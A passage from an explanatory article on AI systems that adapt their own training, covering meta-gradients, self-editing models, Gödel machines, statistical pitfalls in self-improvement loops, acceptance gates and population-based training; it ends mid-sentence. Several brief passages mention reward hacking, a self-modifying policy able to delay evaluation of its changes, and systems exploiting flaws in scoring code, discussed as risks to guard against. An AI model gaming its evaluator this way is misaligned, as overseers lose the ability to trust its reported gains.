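# AI systems that adapt their own training: how reliable are the gains?

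## What does it mean for a system to adapt its own training?

Some machine-learning systems contain two learning processes, one inside the other. The inner process is ordinary training, in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting its internal numbers in response to examples or rewards. The outer process is slower and adjusts how the inner one learns, for instance by changing the size of each adjustment, the formula that computes it, the training data, or the code that runs the training. Researchers call this metalearning, or learning to learn, and the idea dates back to at least the 1980s. It now covers learned optimizers (neural networks that replace the usual update formula), reinforcement learning rules found by computer search, language models that write the material for their own next update, and coding agents that rewrite training programs.

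People still set much of a training run by experience and trial and error, and a better setting improves every run that reuses it, so automating the choice is appealing. It is harder to tell whether the automatic choice really is better. An outer loop can also find settings that only look good because of a lucky run, an easy set of tasks, a poorly tuned baseline or uncounted computing time.

### Ordinary training and the loop around it

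A neural network computes its output from an input and a large collection of numbers called its weights, θ. A loss function scores the output, and a lower loss is better. Training computes the gradient g, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. One gradient step is θ′ = θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, such as a video game, and collects rewards instead of being given the right answers. Training then shifts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

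The training process itself is the inner loop. The training policy is everything that determines how this loop runs: the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the learning rate and its schedule, the loss, the choice of data, and the training code. This differs from a "policy" in reinforcement learning, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Normally a person fixes the training policy before the run starts. In a system that adapts its own training, another component, the meta-policy, chooses or changes the training policy, and an outer loop evaluates those choices by how well the trained model performs.

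This gives an objective with two levels. Let η now stand for every adjustable setting of the training policy (its meta-parameters), and let θ(η) be the weights that training under η produces. The outer loop looks for

η* = argmax over η of E[ J(θ(η)) ]

Here J measures performance, such as accuracy on examples not used in training. E is an average over whatever differs between runs: the task, the order of the data, and the seed (a number that fixes a run's random choices). The inner loop changes θ while keeping η fixed. The outer loop changes η, which can affect J only through training. Evaluating the outer objective therefore requires at least part of a training run, and in practice researchers can only estimate the true average from as many runs as their budget allows.

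The inner loss can differ from J, and sometimes it should. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) adapts the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count in what the agent learns from. Even when the goal is long-run reward, agents often learn better with a discount below 1, especially early in training. The method applies the inner update to one stretch of experience, then measures the new weights on a later, independent stretch, so that a setting isn't rewarded for fitting the first stretch too closely. It holds the discount at a fixed reference value for that measurement, because otherwise the outer loop could raise its score by changing how the score is calculated.

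### One outer step by hand

Suppose the model has a single weight θ, which starts at 1, and the loss is θ²/2. The gradient is θ, so it also starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the weight from 1 to 0.9 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.9²/2 = 0.405.

The chain rule shows how that loss of 0.405 would have changed with a slightly different learning rate. The final loss changes with the new weight at a rate of 0.9, and the new weight changes with the learning rate at a rate of −1 (minus the gradient). The product, −0.9, is the meta-gradient, the derivative of the trained model's performance with respect to a setting of its training. It is negative, so a slightly larger learning rate would have given a smaller loss. An outer step of size 0.1 therefore raises the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Repeating the inner step from θ = 1 then gives a weight of 0.81 and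 a loss of 0.328. Another outer step gives a learning rate of 0.271 and a loss of 0.266. With further outer steps, the learning rate approaches 1, at which a single inner step reaches the minimum exactly.

This toy example has some of the same problems as real systems. The outer loop has its own learning rate, which I set by hand, so adding a level moves the hand-set number without getting rid of it. Also, a rate of 1 is ideal only for this loss. On the steeper loss 3θ²/2, the same rate moves the weight from 1 to −2 and raises the loss from 1.5 to 6.

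Starting again from θ = 1 each time is rarely possible in large training runs, so many methods adjust η during a single run while the weights keep changing. Computing the exact derivative through a long history of updates takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a running approximation that gradually discounts older updates. In its simplest form, the approximation counts only the immediate effect of the settings on the weights, which they say may often be enough. But it gives little credit to a setting whose benefit appears a thousand steps later. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes computing the outer loss after several successive updates and passing the derivative back through all of them.

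### What can serve as the meta-policy

One option is to follow the meta-gradient, as described above. This requires the training update to be differentiable, as most are. The setting being adapted can be a single number or all the weights of a neural network that computes the updates. In a small experiment, Xu and colleagues built a chain of ten states, each with its own discount factor. Every other step gave a reliable reward of 0.1, and the steps between gave rewards that were pure random noise. Over ten seeds, the method learned high discount factors where the reward carried information and low ones where it was noise, as a person who knew the layout would have chosen. In long runs, the derivatives tend to explode or vanish, so researchers usually cut the calculation off after a fixed number of updates, which biases the result.

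Evolutionary search does not need derivatives of the training run. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a common version called evolution strategies. It makes many copies of the meta-parameters, adds different random noise to each, trains an agent with each copy, and moves the meta-parameters towards the noise that went with high scores. It needs only a score at the end of each run, and the copies can train in parallel on one chip. The paper cites earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did.

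Evolution can also work on formulas, by swapping and mutating their parts and keeping the formulas that perform best. This takes a lot of computation. The search that found Lion, an optimizer written as a readable formula, evaluated 30,000 functions for a single seed, even though it started from human-designed optimizers. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation also requires simulating an environment, and Goldie and colleagues left this kind of search out of their experiments because of the computation it requires.

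A language model can propose the candidates instead. In Goldie and colleagues' set-up, the model (OpenAI's o3-mini) receives a description of the inputs available to the algorithm, reads how earlier candidates scored, and writes the next candidate as code. Pipelines like this typically test tens of algorithms, where formula evolution tests thousands. But the search needs a good algorithm to start from. Some of the efficiency therefore presumably comes from people, who supplied that starting algorithm and the machine learning knowledge in the model's training text. That doesn't make the result worse, but it affects how much of the efficiency can be credited to the loop.

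Testing more candidates takes more compute and also makes the winning score less trustworthy. Scores are noisy, so picking the highest one introduces selection bias. Other things equal, the best of 30,000 scores will overstate the winner's true quality by more than the best of 30.

### How much of it is "self"?

The phrase "a system that improves its own training" can describe arrangements that have rather little in common.

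In the weakest form, the outer loop improves a learner other than itself. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes an outer loop that found a learning rule, Disco103, which other agents can then use to train. Those agents get better at their games, but the process that found the rule does not get better at discovering rules.

A system adapts its own training more directly when the model writes its own update. A language model might read a document, write practice questions about it, choose a learning rate, and then be trained on those questions at that rate. The text that specifies the update is called a self-edit. It changes the weights of the model that wrote it, although fixed code written by someone else still runs the training and checks whether it helped. Most uses of "self" allow this kind of outside help. In *Self-Improvement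 of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models, and require only that the loop run without continuous human supervision.

The strongest arrangement is recursive self-improvement proper, in which the improved system carries out the next round of improvement and does it better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement". A search can produce better models for a hundred rounds without the search itself improving.

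The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how hard it can be to classify a real system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own code, tested each new version on coding problems, and kept the working versions in an archive as parents for later ones. Improved agents therefore write their own successors, but the language model inside them stays frozen. Only the harness changes, meaning the code that controls the model's prompts, tools and workflow. The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents also stay fixed. The researchers envisage agents that rewrite training scripts too, but left that to future work. Their claim that the agent becomes better at improving itself rests on their stated assumption that a higher score on coding problems means a greater ability to self-modify, because self-modification is a coding task. That is reasonable up to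 a point, but fixing a bug that somebody has described is not obviously the same skill as working out what is wrong with one's own design.

*Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up that makes the modification procedure itself editable, tests this directly with a control run in which the agent that proposes changes stays at its initial version while the rest of the system evolves. If the full system outperforms the control, some of the gain came from that agent getting better at proposing changes.

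Longer thinking at answer time belongs to none of these. A model that works on a question for ten minutes often does better than one that answers at once, and surveys sometimes classify this as self-improvement. Yang and colleagues, for example, include it as "inference refinement", while noting that the model's parameters need not change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders such methods by how long their effects last. A refined answer lasts only for the episode, a weight update made during use lasts for the session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. Longer thinking runs no inner loop and leaves θ and η unchanged, so the same model answers the next question. Saving the long answers and training on them is different, because it produces a later model to measure.

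### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber did much of the early work on systems that adapt their own training. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. The system should also improve how it improves those strategies. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were clearly too weak. His *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) derived a neural network that could in principle run and improve its own weight-change algorithm.

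Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, reserves "true metalearning" for systems that hold their learning algorithm in a universal programming language and can rewrite it in any computable way, so tuning a learning rate doesn't qualify. Most of the recent literature uses the term more loosely.

A system that can change how it learns needs a way to undo bad changes. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a system that undoes changes that are not followed by a higher rate of reward. Before each change, the system saves the version it will overwrite. It occasionally compares the reward per unit of time since the latest remaining checkpoint with the rate since the checkpoint before that. If the more recent rate is no higher, it restores the old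 version and repeats the comparison with the checkpoints that remain.

Suppose a learner earns 10 points in its first 100 steps and then changes itself. If it has 25 points by step 200, it has earned 0.15 points per step since the change, compared with 0.125 over its whole life, so it keeps the change. If it has only 18 points, the figures are 0.08 and 0.09, so it undoes the change. The time the system spends computing its changes also counts, so a slow piece of learning has to gain enough points to make up for the time it took.

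The experiment used a maze with goals at increasing distances and a program search that made the instructions in successful programs more likely. The check kept only about 16% of the changes in one condition and 6% in the other. Discarding the rest cut the total from 1.82 million steps to 873,000 in the condition where learning carried over from one set of goals to the next, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

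A second experiment put the self-modification instruction inside the policy, so that the instruction could change its own probability of running. This system learned to compute (x + y − z)⁸ in about 10⁸ trials, where random search would need about 10¹⁷. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the system had practised on easier functions first and random search is a weak baseline. Schmidhuber and colleagues also found it difficult to tell how much the system was using self-modification to get better at self-modification. The policy had some control over the timing of the checks, so it could delay the evaluation of a change for a while.

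The Gödel machine was an attempt to do without reward statistics, which can mislead. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function to maximise. One part of the program searches for proofs. The program can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite, so a rewrite that passes is better than every alternative the unchanged program might have found later. Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal in this sense, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

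The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results mean that some improvements can never be proved, and a machine with limited time and memory also misses those whose proofs are too long to find. The practical gap is even wider for modern AI. Zhang and colleagues call it impossible, without restrictive assumptions, to prove that a change to such a system will help. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help in one set-up but confuse the agent in another. Nobody can write down axioms that would settle in advance which will happen.

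The people who built working systems replaced proofs with tests. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the development from the Gödel machine, which relied on proofs, through the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its changes on benchmarks, to systems such as Hyperagents, which can also change their procedure for making changes. Testing made such systems possible to build, but it doesn't guarantee that each change is an improvement. Benchmark scores are noisy, so a system that tries many rewrites and keeps the highest scorers will keep some that were just lucky.

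## How can a real gain be told from noise or overfitting?

Suppose an agent tries a hundred edits to a training script, and one gives a lower loss than the original. No single check can show whether that edit really helps. Rerunning it with different random seeds, for example, won't expose a score that comes from a flaw in the scoring code, because the flaw will produce the same gain on every seed.

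Five checks cover most of the ways a gain can mislead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) cites an audit of 41 papers that found such controls were often missing.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Retrain the winner with fresh seeds | A score that came from one lucky run |
| Score it on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing or tuning it | Meta-overfitting: improvement that does not carry over to other tasks |
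| Compare it with an equal-budget baseline, a rival given the same compute and tuning effort | Credit that belongs to extra compute, or to a badly tuned rival |
| Use an evaluator that the system can neither read nor change | Copied answers, and reward hacking (raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure) |
| Repeat the whole outer loop | A search that happened to go well once |

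### The best of a hundred useless edits

A short calculation shows how much selection bias inflates the winning score. Suppose n candidates all have no effect, and each one's measured gain is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The chance that one gain falls below xσ is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all n fall below it is Φ(x)ⁿ, so this is the distribution of the best one. Its average is

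E[best gain] = σ ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the bell curve itself. For a single candidate this is zero. For 4 candidates it is 1.03σ, for 20 it is 1.87σ, and for 100 it is 2.5σ. For 30,000 candidates, the number in the search that found Lion, it is about 4.1σ.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise, so it can help to spend some runs on repeats. One run on each of 100 candidates gives an inflation of 2.5σ. Using the same 100 runs to test 25 candidates with four seeds each halves the noise after averaging and reduces the inflation to about 1σ, but the loop tries only a quarter as many ideas.

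In practice, candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true effects have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²). This share is a half when s and e are equal, and a tenth when e is three times s. Hu and Tang tested this kind of prediction in loops where a Qwen language model rewrites its own instructions, four versions at a time. When they picked the winner on 16 questions, 1% to 51% of its measured lead remained on other questions, depending on the model and task.

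Researchers often measure the progress of small language models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text it has not seen, where lower is better. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent run 875 experiments on a small model, each with five minutes of training. Repeated runs of the same code showed a noise floor of roughly 0.0003–0.0005 bits per byte. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0004, the best of a hundred useless edits will appear to gain about 0.001 bits per byte.

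That loop contains gains of both kinds. In one phase the agent shrank the main network around a low-compute memory component and lowered the best score from 0.9907 to 0.9587, a drop of about 80 times the noise floor, which is too large to be luck. The roughly 500 experiments that followed lowered it by another 0.0027. The best of 500 useless edits would appear to gain about 0.0012, so luck could account for close to half of the late improvement (or less, if the starting score was already lucky). Some of the late gain is probably real, but finding out which edits produced it would take more repeats.

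A graph of the best score so far is weak evidence of a real gain, because that score can never get worse. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which language models designed detectors of car collisions in dashcam video. After the last of four bug fixes, a power-law curve accounted for 93% of the variation in the best score so far. When Li shuffled the same results into random order, the curve still accounted for 81% on average. Li also concluded that most of the apparent convergence over the full campaign came from the bug fixes.

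### Measuring the noise

The noise floor depends on the model, the task and the length of training, so it has to come from repeated runs of the actual set-up. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a perplexity (another measure of how well a model predicts text) of 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046 across five seeds, for a model with 5.5 million weights. The seeds changed the initial weights but not the order of the data, so the full noise may be larger. The earlier headline result came from the worst of the five seeds, which shows that a single run can also understate how well a method works.

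The error bars in many papers reflect the chance of having picked easy or hard test questions, not the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs that differed only in their random seed was about twice as large as this sampling error. Adding test questions makes the error bars smaller but doesn't show how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

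An acceptance test is also worth trying on a comparison with no real difference. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes doing this with conversation data split into halves that did not really differ. An ordinary test showed at least one difference in 98% of the splits because it treated every turn of a conversation as independent evidence, although a few heavy users supplied many of the turns. Grouping the turns by user and recalibrating the thresholds cut false alarms to 4.5%.

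### When luck becomes the incumbent

A candidate that wins by luck is just one wrong answer in a one-off competition, but in an outer loop it becomes the incumbent that every later candidate has to beat.

Suppose the incumbent is no better than the original, but its recorded score is 2σ too high, and a new candidate is truly better by 1σ. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if its own score is more than 1σ too high, which happens 16% of the time, so the loop will usually reject the real improvement. It will also build later edits on the incumbent's useless one, and an agent that reads the experiment log will treat the false success as evidence of what works.

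Scoring both versions afresh for each comparison keeps a lucky earlier score from carrying over, but a harmful change can still be accepted by chance. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. It still passes a "keep it if it scores higher" rule 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation. Hu and Tang prove that if all proposed changes are slightly harmful, a loop of this kind makes the system steadily worse even though every accepted change scores as a gain.

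It is less clear how much harm a lucky incumbent does in practice. Hu and Tang found that the gains from later accepted changes were overstated by less than a model without this effect predicts, which is consistent with an inflated incumbent score making later changes harder to accept. But they did not isolate the cause, and drawing new scoring questions every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

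### An audit of two spacecraft controllers

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built several of these checks into a research loop. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned the training of a small neural network that learns to steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal-control solver. The spacecraft has to reach a target in the first problem and dock while staying outside a forbidden sphere in the second. The language model could change a fixed list of settings, such as the width of the network and the length of training. It could not change the simulator, the data or the scoring, and it did not see the target score. It ran 57 experiments on the first problem and 23 on the second.

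The audit first measures seed noise, using a fixed baseline configuration that Jain and Linares trained with ten seeds. On the first problem, the baseline missed the target by an average of 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres. On the docking problem, its average score was 8.45, with a standard deviation of 1.55. This score combines distance from the dock with time spent inside the sphere, and lower is better. Results below are given in units of these standard deviations.

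Next, the audit retrains the leading configurations with seeds not used in the search. Each configuration's average score over these new seeds replaces its winning score from the search. A configuration passes only if this average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations. In the docking problem, the run for every seed must also stay outside the sphere.

Finally, the audit undoes the language model's edits one at a time. An edit counts as inert if undoing it changes the result by less than half a standard deviation. Because edits that have little effect alone may matter together, the audit then removes all the inert ones and retrains once more with fresh seeds.

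Both headline gains held up, by 15.0 and 5.2 standard deviations, but on each problem a different configuration replaced the one with the best single run. On the first problem, a network with 640 units per layer had reached 0.094 metres, but one with 512 units was more reproducible, averaging 0.101. The change mattered more for docking, where the configuration with the best single run, 0.33, averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds and varied a lot, while a wider network averaged 0.38.

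Five of the nine edits on the first problem mattered individually. Removing the other four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so Jain and Linares kept them. On the docking problem, only two of the seven edits mattered: more demonstrations and longer training. The learning rate had also looked important until they measured the noise with more seeds.

The baseline's spread is a coarse measure for these later decisions. Half of 0.26 metres is 0.13 metres, which is more than the tuned controller's entire remaining error, so an edit could double that error and still count as inert. Both gains were also very large, over poor baselines, so the audit provides little evidence of how such a loop would handle gains of one or two standard deviations.

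The comparison with random search is weaker evidence than the seed check. Random search over the same settings reduced the error to 0.635 metres in 60 trials, but it sampled shorter training runs than the language model's best configuration used. Jain and Linares acknowledge that this explains part of the gap. A baseline with the same training budget would separate the effect of better choices from that of longer training.

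Locking the scoring code guards against an error that running more seeds would not reveal, because a controller that exploits a flaw in the scoring does so in every run. Evaluator quality also seems to matter in general. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking.

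### Repeating the search as well as the training

Retraining a search's winner measures how good that winner is, but not how good a winner the next search would find. Jain and Linares point out that they could not measure the latter because they ran only one search per problem.

Let σ_train be the variation between training runs of one configuration, and σ_search the variation between the true quality of the winners that different searches find. If researchers run R searches and train each winner m times, the standard error of the method's average result is

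√[(σ_search² + σ_train²/m) / R]

Suppose results have a standard deviation of 2 between searches (σ_search) and 1 between retrainings of the same final model (σ_train). One search followed by ten retrainings then has a standard error of about 2.0, while ten searches with one retraining each reduce it to 0.7. Retraining the final model with extra seeds can't replace a second search, although a second search usually takes far more compute.

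Training noise also adds to σ_search, because a lucky early run can change the direction of the whole search. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives an example from loops that edit a language model's prompt. Each loop started with a harmful instruction in the prompt, and removing it would bring a large gain. With a model of 3 billion weights, loops that kept every higher-scoring edit gained an average of 54 percentage points of accuracy. The standard deviation across five runs was 30 points, so a single run would have been a poor estimate of the average gain.

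*Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2026) describes a design that accounts for both kinds of variation. Each candidate is trained with three seeds before it can replace the current program, and selected programs are then tested with fresh seeds and a hidden evaluation. Each variant of the agent runs ten independent searches.

### Meta-overfitting

An outer loop can find something that works reliably on the tasks it was tuned on and nowhere else. For example, the learning rate of 1 was perfect for the loss θ²/2 but made 3θ²/2 worse. Only testing on other tasks exposes this problem, because rerunning the original task with fresh seeds reproduces the same result.

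The same thing happens within one task when a loop keeps reusing the same scoring examples. Each acceptance gives the loop a little information about which answers score well on those particular examples. After enough rounds, the version it has kept fits the set's peculiarities, and the score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new examples.

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing a scoring set inflates scores, in an experiment whose hypotheses they fixed in advance. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. Each loop reused a scoring set of 16, 64 or 256 examples, and the researchers checked the results on 600 other examples. The final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These loops change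 instructions and leave the weights alone, but a loop that edits training code and keeps whatever scores higher carries the same statistical risk.

The problem is worst when there is little left to gain. Starting from instructions that already worked well, loops with 16 scoring examples reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks. Held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, showed a similar pattern when Hu and Tang started it from its own best program with 16 examples: it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. (Its developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't undermine their published figures.)

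Testing on a small set of examples that the loop has never used helps a lot. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such examples, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of two or three points, which would take a few hundred examples. If the loop starts using the new set to make decisions, it begins to overfit to that set too.

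In standard learning theory, good performance on enough examples is guaranteed to carry over to new ones if the learner chooses from a limited range of possible models. A system that modifies itself can also choose from the models of every learner it might become. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if and only if this combined range has a fixed limit on its capacity (roughly, its ability to fit arbitrary data). Because the guarantee covers every possible distribution of data, a particular system without it won't necessarily overfit, but more of the evidence that its gains are real has to come from testing.

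### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Several groups have tried to replace the rule "keep a change if it scores higher" with a statistical test. ZayxShawn's test runs the current version and the changed one on the same examples and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. It treats the rest as a betting game with a starting stake of 1. Each example that only the changed version gets right multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each one that only the current version gets right halves it. The loop accepts the change if the stake reaches 20.

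If the candidate is no better, the game is at best fair, and a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying the stake by 20. This limit holds whenever the test stops, so the loop can check the result after every example. Eight wins in a row are enough to pass, or ten wins if there is one loss.

ZayxShawn also ran loops in which no real gain was possible and the models' answers varied at random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and in a separate check, 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the gate, the loops accepted fewer than one edit per run and stayed close to where they started.

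Loops with the gate miss some improvements. They captured 14 of an available 18 points, while loops with the simple rule captured all 18 but also accepted some useless changes. A gate with a fixed number of examples has the same problem. In the spacecraft audit, for example, a candidate must win by two standard deviations. With ten seeds on each side and equal spread, a real gain of one standard deviation would pass only about 1% of the time.

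The betting gate limits the chance of error in each decision but not over the whole run. At 5% each, a hundred useless edits could still produce five false acceptances. The Statistical Gödel Machine, a method described in *TAME* (2026), spreads one error allowance over all rounds, so that the chance of accepting any harmful change in the whole run stays below a set level. This makes each test harder for an edit to pass. Dividing 5% equally among a hundred edits would raise the target in the betting game from 20 to 2,000, and the candidate would need 19 straight wins instead of eight. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) extends the idea to an unlimited series of edits by shrinking the allowance as the series goes on, but it offers no proof that the combined method is safe when the system proposing the edits can exploit weaknesses in the test.

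Another weakness of the simple rule is that the average score can rise while the system loses abilities it had. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a gate that weighs newly solved examples against newly broken ones and keeps the current version when the evidence is unclear. According to *TAME*, agents with this gate finished with higher scores than agents with the simple rule in all 20 settings tested.

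In Hu and Tang's planned comparison, no gate reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs. A gate calibrated on earlier pilot runs finished 2.1 points lower on average, and one that chose a candidate on half the examples and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points lower, though either difference could be due to chance. On sorting questions by type, a conventional significance test finished 7.4 points lower with one model and 12.3 lower with another. With only 16 examples, such a test at the 5% level can accept a candidate only if it gets at least five more right than the incumbent, an apparent gain of 31 points.

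The disagreement probably comes from the size of the real gains. In ZayxShawn's main experiments, there was either one very large gain or none, which are the easiest cases for a strict gate. In Hu and Tang's loops, the real gains were moderate, and the small scoring set could not reliably distinguish them from luck. Using more examples helped there more than changing the rule did. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 256 raised the real gain on sorting questions from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation and made no clear difference on mathematics.

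Even a perfect gate can detect only the effects that show up in the scoring examples. *TAME* cites a case found by Nguyen and colleagues in which an agent deletes one of several overlapping rules. The deletion changes none of the measured scores, so it passes the gates, and the loss shows up only when a different model runs the agent.

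## Do learned optimizers and self-adjusting settings beat well-tuned standard training?

The standard baseline for most training runs is Adam, a hand-designed optimizer from 2014, or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, so weights with small but consistent gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Tuning usually means trying several learning rates, with a schedule that raises the rate over the first few percent of the run and then lowers it towards zero.

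An outer loop can compete with well-tuned standard training by adjusting the settings during the run or by replacing the update formula. Population-based training adjusts settings without the derivatives that meta-gradients need.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind. A typical version works like this:

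1. Start training 20 to 40 copies of a model in parallel, each with its own random weights and randomly drawn settings.
2. After a fixed number of steps, score every copy on the measure that matters, such as game reward or accuracy on examples not used in training.
3. Replace each copy in the bottom 20% with a clone of one from the top 20%, taking both its weights and its settings.
4. Multiply each of the clone's settings by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, then continue training until the next comparison.

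The clones keep their trained weights, so the search takes about as long as one training run, but it needs as many machines as there are copies. It produces a schedule for each setting, rather than the single fixed value that an ordinary search produces.

The original experiments compared population-based training mainly with random search, which used the same number of copies but kept each copy's settings fixed throughout. Population-based training raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of a 3D environment, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six StarCraft II tasks.

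The translation experiment had a tougher baseline, a schedule already heavily tuned by hand and by automated search. On English-to-German translation, the test score rose from 22.30 to 22.65 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That is a small gain for a population of 32 models. The schedule the method found also looked much like the hand-made one, which is reassuring about the method but leaves less room for improvement over the baseline.

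### Short-horizon bias

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method is greedy. It compares the copies after a short stretch of training, and the best learning rate for the next few steps is often not the best one for the whole run.

To see why, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the loss is x²/2 + y²/200, which is steep in x and shallow in y. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 20, so the loss is 2.5. Each measured gradient for x contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A step with learning rate η changes x² to (1 − η)²x² + η² on average and multiplies y by 1 − η/100.

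| Learning rate | Average loss after 10 steps | Average loss after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| 1 throughout | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| 1 for 180 steps, then 0.1 | 2.14 | 0.08 |

The low rate reduces the loss almost at once by damping the noise in x, but y then hardly moves. An outer loop that compared the two rates over ten steps at a time would choose 0.1 every time and finish with a loss of 1.37. The best of the three schedules looks worse than the low rate at first and lowers the rate only near the end.

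Population-based training can also do worse than a hand-tuned schedule on real problems. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures. Population-based training cut the learning rate from the start, and the schedules it found gave an average test accuracy of 71.7%. A hand-tuned schedule that kept the rate high for much longer gave 76.6%.

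Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. In one group, copies still compete on current accuracy. In the others, a copy's score depends on how fast its weights improve when a separate worker trains them with the settings of a greedier group. This assumes that, of two networks with the same accuracy and similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. With up to 50 copies training at once, the new schedules reached 76.5% on ImageNet, which matched what people had already worked out. The method could still be worth the extra computation on a problem for which nobody has a good schedule.

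Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) used a simpler remedy in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. They divided 32 agents into four groups that compare their members every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one from a faster group, its weights and settings can both replace the faster agent's. Only weights can move from a faster group to a slower one, which keeps settings that favor short-term gains out of the slower groups.

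They tested this on five simulated robots, tuning the learning rate and a setting that controls how much the agent explores. The table gives the reward of each method's best agent out of 32 after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of results from seven seeds.

| Robot | Random search | Population-based training | Multiple frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
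| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Plain population-based training fell behind random search on four of the five robots, although it had been level or ahead on most of them after 50 million steps. An experimenter who stopped there would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which method to use.

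Better settings explain only part of the new method's advantage. When Doulazmi and colleagues kept every agent on the default settings and only cloned weights, the multi-frequency version still improved performance substantially. Some agents happen to find a good way of moving early in training, and cloning copies it to other agents. The resulting agent really is better, so this isn't selection bias in the usual sense. But the advantage is in that agent's weights, so someone who reuses its learning rate schedule with a new seed may not get it.

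### An optimizer that is itself a neural network

A learned optimizer replaces Adam's formula with a small neural network. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a standard design. For each weight in the model, the network takes in the gradient, some running averages of past gradients and a few other statistics. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by

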